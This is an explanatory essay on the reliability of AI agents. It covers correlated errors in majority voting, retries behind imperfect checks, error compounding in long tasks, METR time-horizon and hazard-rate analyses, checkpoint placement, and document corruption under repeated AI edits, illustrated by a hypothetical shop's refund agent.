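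On five of the six questions, the AI estimates were closer together than the human ones. For the trend in market efficiency, the middle 80% of AI estimates ran from −4.1% to 3.4% a year, compared with −23.7% to 3.7% for the human teams. The AI estimates were similar partly because the runs made the same choices. In the two questions whose methods Huang and colleagues list, every AI run fitted a straight line to estimate the trend, compared with about 36% of the human teams. No AI run removed or adjusted outliers in either question, while about a third of the human teams did. Three other OpenAI models made similar choices.

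On the more complex questions, the typical AI estimate also tended to differ from the typical human one. Huang and colleagues call these differences "AI errors" but caution that the human results are not necessarily right. Many human teams averaged percentage changes, which biases the estimate when the changes are daily, and the AI runs avoided this. The study therefore doesn't show that the AI results were less accurate. But the 158 runs of one model used far fewer methods than the 164 human teams, so agreement among the runs is weak evidence that their method is sound.

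### Majority votes

For yes-or-no decisions, the equivalent of averaging is a majority vote. Suppose that the shop runs its agent three times on every case and follows the majority. If each vote is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p = 3%, this is 0.26%, so errors fall from 120 a day to about 11.

Now suppose that one percentage point of the 3% error rate comes from cases where all three votes are wrong together, perhaps those involving an ambiguous clause in the returns policy. Voting can't correct those 40 errors, but it removes most of the others, leaving about 45 in total.

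| Votes per case | Errors a day if independent | Errors a day if one point is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | 11 | 45 |
| 5 | 1 | 40 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 40 |

Three votes would still save the shop about $1,500 a day, which may well exceed the cost of running the agent two more times. Going from three votes to five would save only about $90 more.

Voting can also increase errors, because it favors whichever answer is more common. If each vote on some difficult type of case is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time. If an agent always fails the same 3% of cases, adding more votes doesn't help.

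### How independent are the voters?

Software engineers faced this question long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, and the versions vote on each output. The method assumes that the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment.

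The programs then ran on a million random cases. Individually they were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

Some of the students had independently made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. More than one overlooked that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than theory predicts, but they did not conclude that it was useless, and they noted that they had tested only one small program.

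*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages, using various models. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the joint failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

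Voting still helped considerably. The average program failed 387 times in a million cases, while the average group of three failed 131 times. About two-thirds of the groups never failed. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once in a million cases.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would have produced 33% and 13%. Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others, but shared errors make a majority vote less reliable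 whatever their cause. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

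Newer models have not solved the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses to a prompt was better. On a set of 400 pairs, each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The number of independent voters that would give an equally stable average is

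k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

where k is the number of voters and r is now the correlation between their errors on the same case. For these three models, it is about 1.4. Their majority was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than the 92% average for one model. On a second set, about safety, the majority was right 68% of the time and the average model 71%.

The comparison with people is less clear. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These figures suggest a second human opinion often adds more than a second AI opinion, at least in forecasting.

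Sampling the same model again usually adds even less than asking a different model. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) analyzed 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers were correct. It treated each vote as the result of a hidden score and estimated the correlation between two voters' scores. This correlation averaged about 0.6 for openly available models from different families. For repeated samples from one model, the mean was 0.84 and the median was 1.00, so a vote among three samples improved decisions very little.

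In a simplified version of their model, where all voters are equally accurate and equally correlated, the error rate of an unlimited number of voters is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a)/√ρ)

Here, a is the accuracy of one voter, ρ is the correlation between hidden scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At the refund desk's accuracy of 97%, a correlation of 0.6 would leave about 30 errors a day no matter how many models voted, and a correlation of 0.84 would leave about 80. The shop's own correlations could be quite different, but it can estimate them by running several voters on cases with known answers.

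### A million steps without an error

Repeated samples from one model can work very well on the right task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used them to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. If the model got one move in a thousand wrong, roughly its error rate on its shorter answers, a single pass would contain about a thousand mistakes.

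Their system asked a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for one move at a time, and kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability a, and the only competition is a single wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / [1 + ((1 − a)/a)^m]

where m is the required lead. With a = 99.9% and m = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves. The system completed the whole puzzle without an error.

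Several features of the task made this possible. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Each request included just the current position and the previous move, which kept the steps small and uniform. Every step had one correct answer, so a program could count identical answers as votes. No wrong move took effect during the voting.

The model's errors were also almost independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. Meyerson and colleagues made joint errors even less common by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these often came from a confused attempt. Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

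These results probably differ from Li and Hai's because the errors are of a different kind. A model that can make a move correctly but occasionally slips will usually get it right on another attempt, while a model that misjudges a claim because it lacks some knowledge will usually misjudge it again. At the refund desk, repeated votes might catch a misread order number but not a misunderstanding of the returns policy.

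### Retries behind a check

Instead of voting, an agent can try a task, run an automatic check on the result, and try again if the check rejects it. If the check is perfect, pass@k is the chance that this succeeds within k attempts. An imperfect check lets some wrong results through.

Suppose that 70% of attempts are right and all of those pass the check, while 10% of the wrong ones also pass. In 100 attempts, the check accepts 70 right results and 3 wrong ones, so 3 out of 73, or 4.1%, of accepted results are wrong. A retry has the same odds as the first attempt, so this share remains 4.1% however often the agent retries. In general,

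wrong share of accepted results = (1 − s)f / [s + (1 − s)f]

where s is the share of attempts that are right and f is the share of wrong attempts that pass. The number of retries doesn't appear in the formula.

| Attempts allowed | Right result accepted | Wrong result accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 3.0% | 27% |
| 2 | 88.9% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Unlimited | 95.9% | 4.1% | 0% |

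Retries mainly turn cases with no result into cases with a right one, which can be very useful. They also let slightly more wrong results through in total. To make accepted results more trustworthy, the shop has to improve the check or the agent. If only 1% of wrong attempts passed the check, the share of accepted results that are wrong would fall to 0.4%. If the agent were right on 90% of attempts and the check stayed the same, that share would fall to 1.1%.

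This arithmetic assumes that every case is equally hard. Suppose the agent always solves 70% of cases and never solves the other 30%, and each wrong attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing the check. After one attempt, 4.1% of accepted results are wrong, as before. After up to ten attempts, 22% are wrong, because each retry on a case the agent can't solve is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. With unlimited retries, every case is eventually accepted and 30% are wrong. Sending a case to a person after two or three failed attempts prevents most of this increase.

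## How do errors compound within one long task?

The 4,000 daily decisions at the refund desk are separate cases, so a mistake about one customer doesn't affect the others. In other work, each step depends on the one before it. Suppose the agent also reconciles the shop's refunds with its bank account once a month. This takes 100 steps, each starting from the balance the previous step produced. One mistake makes the final balance wrong, even if the agent gets the other 99 steps right.

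### Success after n steps

If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, two steps are both right with probability p × p, and

success after n steps = p^n

This has the same form as pass^k, with the steps of one attempt in place of repeated attempts. To find how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to s, set p^n equal to s and take logarithms of both sides:

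n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 80% | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 5% | 7 | 23 |
| 99% | 37% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

At 97% accuracy, the shop earned $17,600 a day on separate refunds, but the reconciliation would fail 19 times out of 20. The table also shows that raising accuracy per step by 0.9 percentage points, from 99% to 99.9%, makes the feasible task ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests made of short tasks can therefore make progress appear to be slowing while the length of task a model can complete is still growing fast.

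The formula assumes that the error rate is constant and independent from step to step, and that the agent never repairs a slip.

The steps of a real task are not equally hard, and for a given average accuracy, these differences make success less likely. If an agent is always right on 99 steps and always wrong on the hundredth, its average accuracy is 99% and it never completes the task. Differences between runs have the opposite effect. If accuracy is 99.5% per step in half of all runs and 98.5% in the other half, the average is still 99%, but 41% of runs succeed, compared with 37% when accuracy is 99% in every run, because more of the errors fall in runs that would have failed anyway.

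Repair has a larger effect. Suppose that the agent slips on 1% of steps, but notices and corrects 80% of its slips before they spoil anything. Only 0.2% of steps then leave a lasting error, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 82%. In general, if the agent slips with probability q and repairs a share r of its slips,

success after n steps = [1 − q(1 − r)]^n

Repairing 80% of slips makes it feasible to do tasks about five times as long, just as making 80% fewer slips would. A supervisor can therefore help an agent with long tasks by making slips easier to notice and reverse, for example by giving it a running total to compare with the bank's.

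AI agents seem to have improved recently in part because they correct more of their mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) write that agents can complete longer tasks mainly because they are more reliable and better able to adapt to mistakes.

### Do slips lead to more slips?

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a simple task that requires no planning or knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, it receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running sum and reports the new sum.

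Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they answered without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, but the models' accuracy started higher and fell over time.

A model may do worse simply because the conversation has become long, or because it now contains the model's own mistakes. To separate these two causes, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers to control what share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

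Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. The harm was smaller for larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was clean. But the more errors the record contained, the less accurate the next answer was, and larger models did no better in this respect. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one.

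Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, mostly did not show this effect. At turn 100, the accuracy of the Qwen3 reasoning models stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They worked out each new turn without referring to their earlier answers. Their training, which rewards correct results, may also have weakened their tendency to continue a pattern.

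Two other remedies gave mixed results. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped a good deal, but this works only if the agent doesn't need the older ones. Telling models to recheck the previous sum before each turn helped less. The Gemma3 models improved at first, until the extra text filled the space available for the conversation. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

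Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the p^n model, those lengths correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps, one in 1,900 and one in 540. These figures are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all three. A supervisor can still use the experiment's method to test a current agent, by putting known errors in its history and checking whether its later work gets worse.

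Something similar happens in less artificial work, though the evidence is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read another team's annotated records of failed agent runs and found that the agent had repeated or built on an earlier mistake in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA's general-assistant tasks, 33% in a simulated online shop and 48% in a simulated household. In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results until it failed. These percentages are rough because deciding which step was wrong takes judgment.

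### Measuring tasks in human time

Few real tasks divide into equal steps. METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. METR defines an agent's *time horizon* as the length of task the agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to the expert's working time, not the agent's.

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of the successful attempts, or uses estimates where it has no reliable timings. It then runs the agent about six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best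 models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains what counts as one task. It treats a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. By the same reasoning, a day of 4,000 refund decisions is a short task repeated 4,000 times, while the monthly reconciliation is a single long task.

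An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours may succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance on every task, all six runs of a task would have had the same result only about 3% of the time. Tasks of similar length evidently differ a great deal in how hard they are for the agent, and this became central to a dispute about how agents fail.

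### Does the failure rate fall as a task goes on?

The *hazard rate* is the chance of failing at the next moment of a task, given no failure so far. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that this rate is constant for each minute of the time a human would need for the task. This is the p^n model with minutes in place of steps. In this model, the chance of success falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

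Ord showed that this curve, which has one adjustable number instead of two, fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve. If the model is right, it suggests that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents rarely recover from a failed part.

METR's human testers did not fit the constant-rate pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would predict 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.) Ord thought that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, but added that pooling testers of different ability could produce the same curve. In a footnote, he applied the same caution to agents, because some tasks may be harder per minute than others.

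In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull distribution:

success at length t = exp[−(t/λ)^k]

Here λ sets the overall scale, and k determines how the hazard rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant if k equals 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, and lower still for people, at about 0.37. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave a typical k of 0.6 for AI agents. On this view, agents succeed more often than a constant hazard rate would predict on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and less often on shorter ones.

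The difference is greatest when a supervisor wants high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant rate implies a 99% horizon of about nine minutes, while a Weibull curve with k at 0.6 implies about 30 seconds. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. The data don't show which curve is right, so nobody knows these agents' 99% horizons even roughly.

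### Easy tasks mixed with hard ones

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a time-horizon curve can't show that the hazard rate falls within a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant rate, can produce exactly the same curve.

Suppose that half of all tasks are hard for the agent, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The agent then succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks, 56% of two-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks. No task becomes safer as it goes on, but the successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easy ones. Reading these figures as the history of a single typical task would therefore wrongly suggest that the chance of failure falls from 28% in the first hour to 7% in the tenth.

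Zhao shows that if tasks differ enough, the error rate can appear to fall overall even when it rises within each task. Hamilton's estimates therefore set a lower limit for k within a task but no upper limit.

Repeated runs of the same task can provide the missing information. If the hazard rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task involve as much risk as one run of an equally hard two-hour task, so the chance that both runs succeed should equal the chance that the single longer run succeeds. In the example, both runs of a one-hour task succeed 25% of the time if it is hard and 87% if it is easy. The average is 56%, the same as the success rate on two-hour tasks.

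If the rate instead falls during a task, the second hour is safer than the first, and a single run has to be more than twice as long to match the risk of two short ones. If the rate rises, less than twice as long is enough. In Zhao's version of the Weibull model, the multiple is

2^(1/k)

So a multiple above 2 indicates a falling rate and a multiple below 2 a rising one.

Zhao applied this test to METR's two public releases of results from individual runs. No model in either release had a 95% interval for the multiple that lay entirely above 2, so the data don't show a falling rate. For the strongest models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, the estimates were below 2, which suggests a rising rate. In the newer release, they ranged from about 1.3 to 1.7.

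| Runs compared | Older release: strongest models with interval entirely below 2 | Newer release: strongest models with interval entirely below 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, only tasks that people had completed under timing | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

Runs launched together may share a technical fault that makes them succeed or fail together, which would make the rate appear to rise. The comparison between batches guards against this. The greatest weakness is in the last row, where the evidence for a rising rate disappeared from the newer release when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times.

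These results also depend on assumptions that can't be verified with METR's data. Runs of the same task must be independent once its difficulty is accounted for. The mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length, and METR's choice of which tasks to run or rerun must not distort that mix. The success curve must have the S-shape that METR assumes. The first hour of a two-hour task must also resemble a one-hour task, because otherwise the results don't show what happens during a task.

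If the estimates are right, they have two possible explanations. Agents may become more likely to fail as a task proceeds, as self-conditioning would predict. Or tasks that take people twice as long may be more than twice as hard for agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives some support to the second explanation. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, it found that difficulty for AI hardly changes across tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, but rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

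Zhao suggests a more direct experiment that cuts the same task off at several lengths and runs each version repeatedly. Until someone does this on realistic work, a supervisor has no good reason to assume that the risk falls once an agent has gotten through the first hours safely.

### How much shorter is the 80% horizon?

Under a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. Ord compared this with METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon was 15 minutes and 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. The gap is usually wider for newer models. The table uses Zhao's fits to METR's newer release, whose most recent models date from early 2026. Zhao's method differs somewhat from METR's, so the horizons don't exactly match those METR publishes.

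| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon under a constant rate | 80% horizon from the fitted curve | Fitted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.6 hours | 70 minutes | 55 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 hours | 78 minutes | 42 minutes | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 52 minutes | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 7.8 hours | 150 minutes | 63 minutes | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.1 hours | 214 minutes | 68 minutes | 0.10 |

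For the ten strongest models in the release, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon runs from 0.10 to 0.25. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon nearly three times that of GPT-5, but its 80% horizon is only about 60% longer. A company that compared the two by their 50% horizons would overestimate Claude Opus 4.6's advantage on work that needs an 80% success rate.

These horizons are uncertain, especially the long ones, because METR has few tasks that take people more than a day. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve fitting shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In *Robustness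 check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could move all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would hardly change the doubling time.

An agent's horizon on a company's own work may be much shorter than on METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which relied on a general index of benchmark scores instead of direct tests. Even so, timing a few dozen of the company's own tasks would serve a supervisor better than relying on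 a published horizon.

### Where to place checkpoints

A *checkpoint* is a point at which a person or program checks the work so far before the agent continues. If the check finds an error, the agent goes back to the previous checkpoint and redoes the work since then. Frequent checks take more effort, but they reduce the amount of work wasted after an undetected error.

Suppose that a task has n steps, with a checkpoint every m steps, and that each check costs as much as c steps. One pass through a part costs m + c, and the part is right with probability p^m, so the agent needs 1/p^m passes on average. The task has n/m parts, which gives

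expected cost = (n/m) × (m + c) / p^m

For the monthly reconciliation, take 100 steps, 99% accuracy and a check that costs as much as five steps.

| Steps between checks | Expected cost, in steps |
|---|---|
| 100 (only at the end) | 287 |
| 50 | 182 |
| 20 | 153 |
| 10 | 166 |
| 5 | 210 |
| 1 | 606 |

Checking every 20 steps takes about half as much total effort as checking only at the end, and a quarter as much as checking every step. The best interval is roughly √(c/q), where c is the effort of one check and q is the error rate per step. Because of the square root, a much more reliable agent should be checked only moderately less often. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the best interval grows from 20 steps to about 68. At the 1% rate, any interval between 10 and 35 steps keeps total effort within about 10% of the minimum.

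This calculation assumes a perfect check, equally hard steps and work that the agent can redo. If some steps are harder than others, the checks should come right after the hard ones. For example, if most slips in the reconciliation happen when the agent matches refunds in foreign currencies, a check right after that part will save more work than one at the halfway mark. A step that nobody can undo, such as sending the final accounts to the tax office, needs its own check beforehand, even if the last check was recent.

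An early check is useful whichever side is right about hazard rates, because it helps show whether the agent's task is easy or hard. In the example with easy and hard tasks, 88% of the runs that fail within the first hour are on hard tasks, so after an early failure the supervisor should consider giving the job to a person instead of letting the agent try again. A run that has passed three hours of checks has an 87% chance of being on an easy task, up from 50% at the start. That is a reason to trust the run more, but it doesn't mean the remaining hours are safer than the earlier ones.

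After the early check, spacing the remaining checks evenly is a sensible default. A supervisor who records where errors first arise, rather than where someone notices them, can then move the checks closer together in the parts that fail most. If errors cluster late in the task, self-conditioning is one possible cause. To test for this, the supervisor can restart some runs from the last checkpoint with the failed attempts removed from the agent's record, and compare them with runs that keep the full record.

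Published horizons are only a starting point for spacing the checks. If the shop wants four in five parts to pass, the fitted figures for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest checking after each stretch of work that would take a person about an hour. Assuming a constant rate would have given three and a half hours. An hour-long part of a longer job may be harder or easier than a self-contained one-hour task, so the shop should adjust the interval once it sees how many parts pass.

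## How does damage build up in files and code that agents keep changing?

Checkpoints protect a single task because the agent can go back and redo the work. But much of what agents produce remains after the task ends, in customer records, spreadsheets and software that other people and agents will use and change again. An error there stays until someone fixes it, and it may cause errors in later work that relies on it.

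### Errors that stay

Suppose that the refund agent also updates customer records, and that each of its 120 daily errors leaves a wrong entry, such as a return marked as never received. The shop now has to watch the number of *standing errors*, meaning those that nobody has repaired yet. Each day,

change in standing errors = new errors − repaired errors

With 120 new errors a day, if staff repair 2% of standing errors daily, the number of standing errors rises until repairs equal new errors, at 120/0.02, or 6,000. The average error then lasts 50 days. If staff instead repair at most 100 errors a day, the number grows by 20 a day without limit.

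The 2% pattern is likely when people come across errors while doing other work, because they find twice as many when there are twice as many. The limit of 100 is likely when a repair team has fixed hours. Many workplaces probably have both, with people reporting a share of the errors and a team repairing them until it runs out of time.

| Time since the start | 2% repaired daily | 100 repaired daily | 2% repaired daily, but never more than 100 |
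|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2,700 | 600 | 2,700 |
| 100 days | 5,200 | 2,000 | 5,200 |
| 300 days | 6,000 | 6,000 | 9,200 |
| One year | 6,000 | 7,300 | 10,500 |

If a shop finds 2% of its errors each day, a limit of 100 repairs a day makes no difference for almost three months. Once there are more than 5,000 unrepaired errors, the shop finds more than it can repair, and the backlog grows every day from then on. A supervisor who looked only at new errors would see 120 a day throughout.

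A limit on repairs also changes how much a more accurate agent helps. If the error rate falls from 3% to 2%, the agent makes 80 new errors a day instead of 120. When repairs fix 2% of standing errors each day, the total settles at 4,000 instead of 6,000. When repairs are limited to 100 a day, the backlog shrinks by 20 a day until it is gone, instead of growing by 20 a day.

So far, old errors have not caused new ones. But if the agent reads a record that wrongly shows a missing return, it may refuse a valid refund and record the refusal. Suppose that each standing error causes another with probability g each day, and that staff repair a share d of standing errors. With e errors a day from other causes, the number settles at

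standing errors = e / (d − g)

With d at 2% and g at 1%, the number of errors levels off at 12,000, twice as many as before. If g is as high as d, it keeps growing. Faster repair therefore both removes errors and gives them less time to cause others.

### Twenty edits to the same document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how well documents survive repeated editing by AI. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each of the 310 test cases contains a real document, five to ten editing tasks, and related files the model doesn't need.

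Every edit comes with an instruction that reverses it. In one case, the model splits an organization's accounts into files by type of expense, then merges them back into a single file in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original document, so the testers can measure damage without writing a correct answer for each edit. Ten round trips make 20 interactions.

Each edit takes place in a new session with no record of the earlier ones, so mistakes carry over only through the document. Self-conditioning, which can make errors compound within a single run, therefore can't explain the results.

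A separate program for each field compares the final document with the original. For a recipe, it compares the ingredients, steps and tips. The score drops if 200 grams of butter becomes 800 grams, but not if it becomes 0.2 kilograms.

After 20 interactions, the 19 models had lost or corrupted an average of 50% of the content, and the best three had lost or corrupted an average of about 25%. Python code was the exception, since 17 models preserved at least 98% of it. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preserved that much in only 11 of the 52 fields.

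Most of the damage by the strongest models was hard to see. Only about a quarter of the damage by the two Claude models was missing content. The rest was content that was still there but wrong, so someone who checked only that a file was about the right length would have missed it.

### Does each edit do the same damage?

If every round trip did the same proportional damage as the first, a model that preserved 94.3% of a document after one round trip would preserve 0.943^10, or 56%, after ten. GPT-5.4 and the other models in the table did better than that.

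| Model | Preserved after 2 interactions | Predicted after 20 at a constant rate | Measured after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |

Repetition explains some of the slowdown. Most test cases have fewer than ten editing tasks, so the later round trips repeat earlier edits, and a repeated edit does less new damage. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 preserved 87% of the content after ten round trips of the same edit, but only 67% when the edits varied. Damage might therefore be greater in real work with more varied edits than in the main results.

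Differences between documents probably also explain some of the slowdown. Most of the damage to fragile documents happens early, so the average loss slows afterward, much as a mix of easy and hard tasks can make an agent's hazard rate seem to fall.

When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions, damage kept building up, but more slowly. GPT-5.4's score fell from 73% after 20 interactions to 59% after 100. The test has no repair step, so nothing offsets the new errors.

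A short trial can also give a misleading ranking of models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten. A company that wants an agent to maintain a document for months should test it on a long series of edits.

### A few large failures

Average scores fall smoothly, but individual documents' scores mostly fall in sudden drops. Laban and colleagues counted a *critical failure* whenever a single round trip lowered a document's score by at least 10 points. These failures accounted for 81% to 86% of the damage done by the three best models. Between failures, a round trip often left a document almost unchanged.

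Stronger models had critical failures later and less often. By the end of the test, at least one had occurred in 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, 55% of GPT-5.4's, and 96% of those by GPT-4o, a much older model.

This pattern makes the damage easier to control, because a large change is easier to detect than many small ones. For example, after the agent splits the accounts, a program can check that the number of entries and the total amount haven't changed, and restore the earlier version if they have. In an average GPT-5.4 run, the drops in score added up to about 33 points, and critical failures caused 26 of them. A check that caught and reversed all of those failures would leave about 6 points of damage, if the agent then made the edits correctly.

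The check has to suit the type of document. Laban and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 as a general judge of whether two documents had the same content. When the documents were similar in length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the specialized scores. AI judges also tended to rate damaged documents too highly, because the damaged versions still looked much like the originals.

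Giving the agent less material also helps. In a test on five types of document, GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of documents about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long after 20 interactions, but only 60% of those ten times as long. In the main test, removing the unneeded files raised its score from 71.5% to 77.8%. The refund shop could let the agent see and change only one customer's record at a time instead of the whole file.

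### Would better tools prevent the damage?

In the main test, the models had no tools and had to write out the whole document for each edit, which gave them a chance to alter parts that should have stayed the same. A person would normally change only the relevant lines, and many agents can too.

Laban and colleagues therefore gave four GPT models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools, by about 6 points on average, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. But the tools didn't include a simple command for replacing one passage. GPT-5.4 made 45% of its edits by running code and 49% by writing files itself, so about half of its edits still carried the original risk. The result shows that access to tools isn't enough, but it is little evidence of how a well-designed editing system would perform.

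Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* acknowledges this limit. It describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking, and says the benchmark's tools are not representative of commercial systems. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and software designed for the type of document. That is plausible, but the post gives no measurements of how much these measures help.

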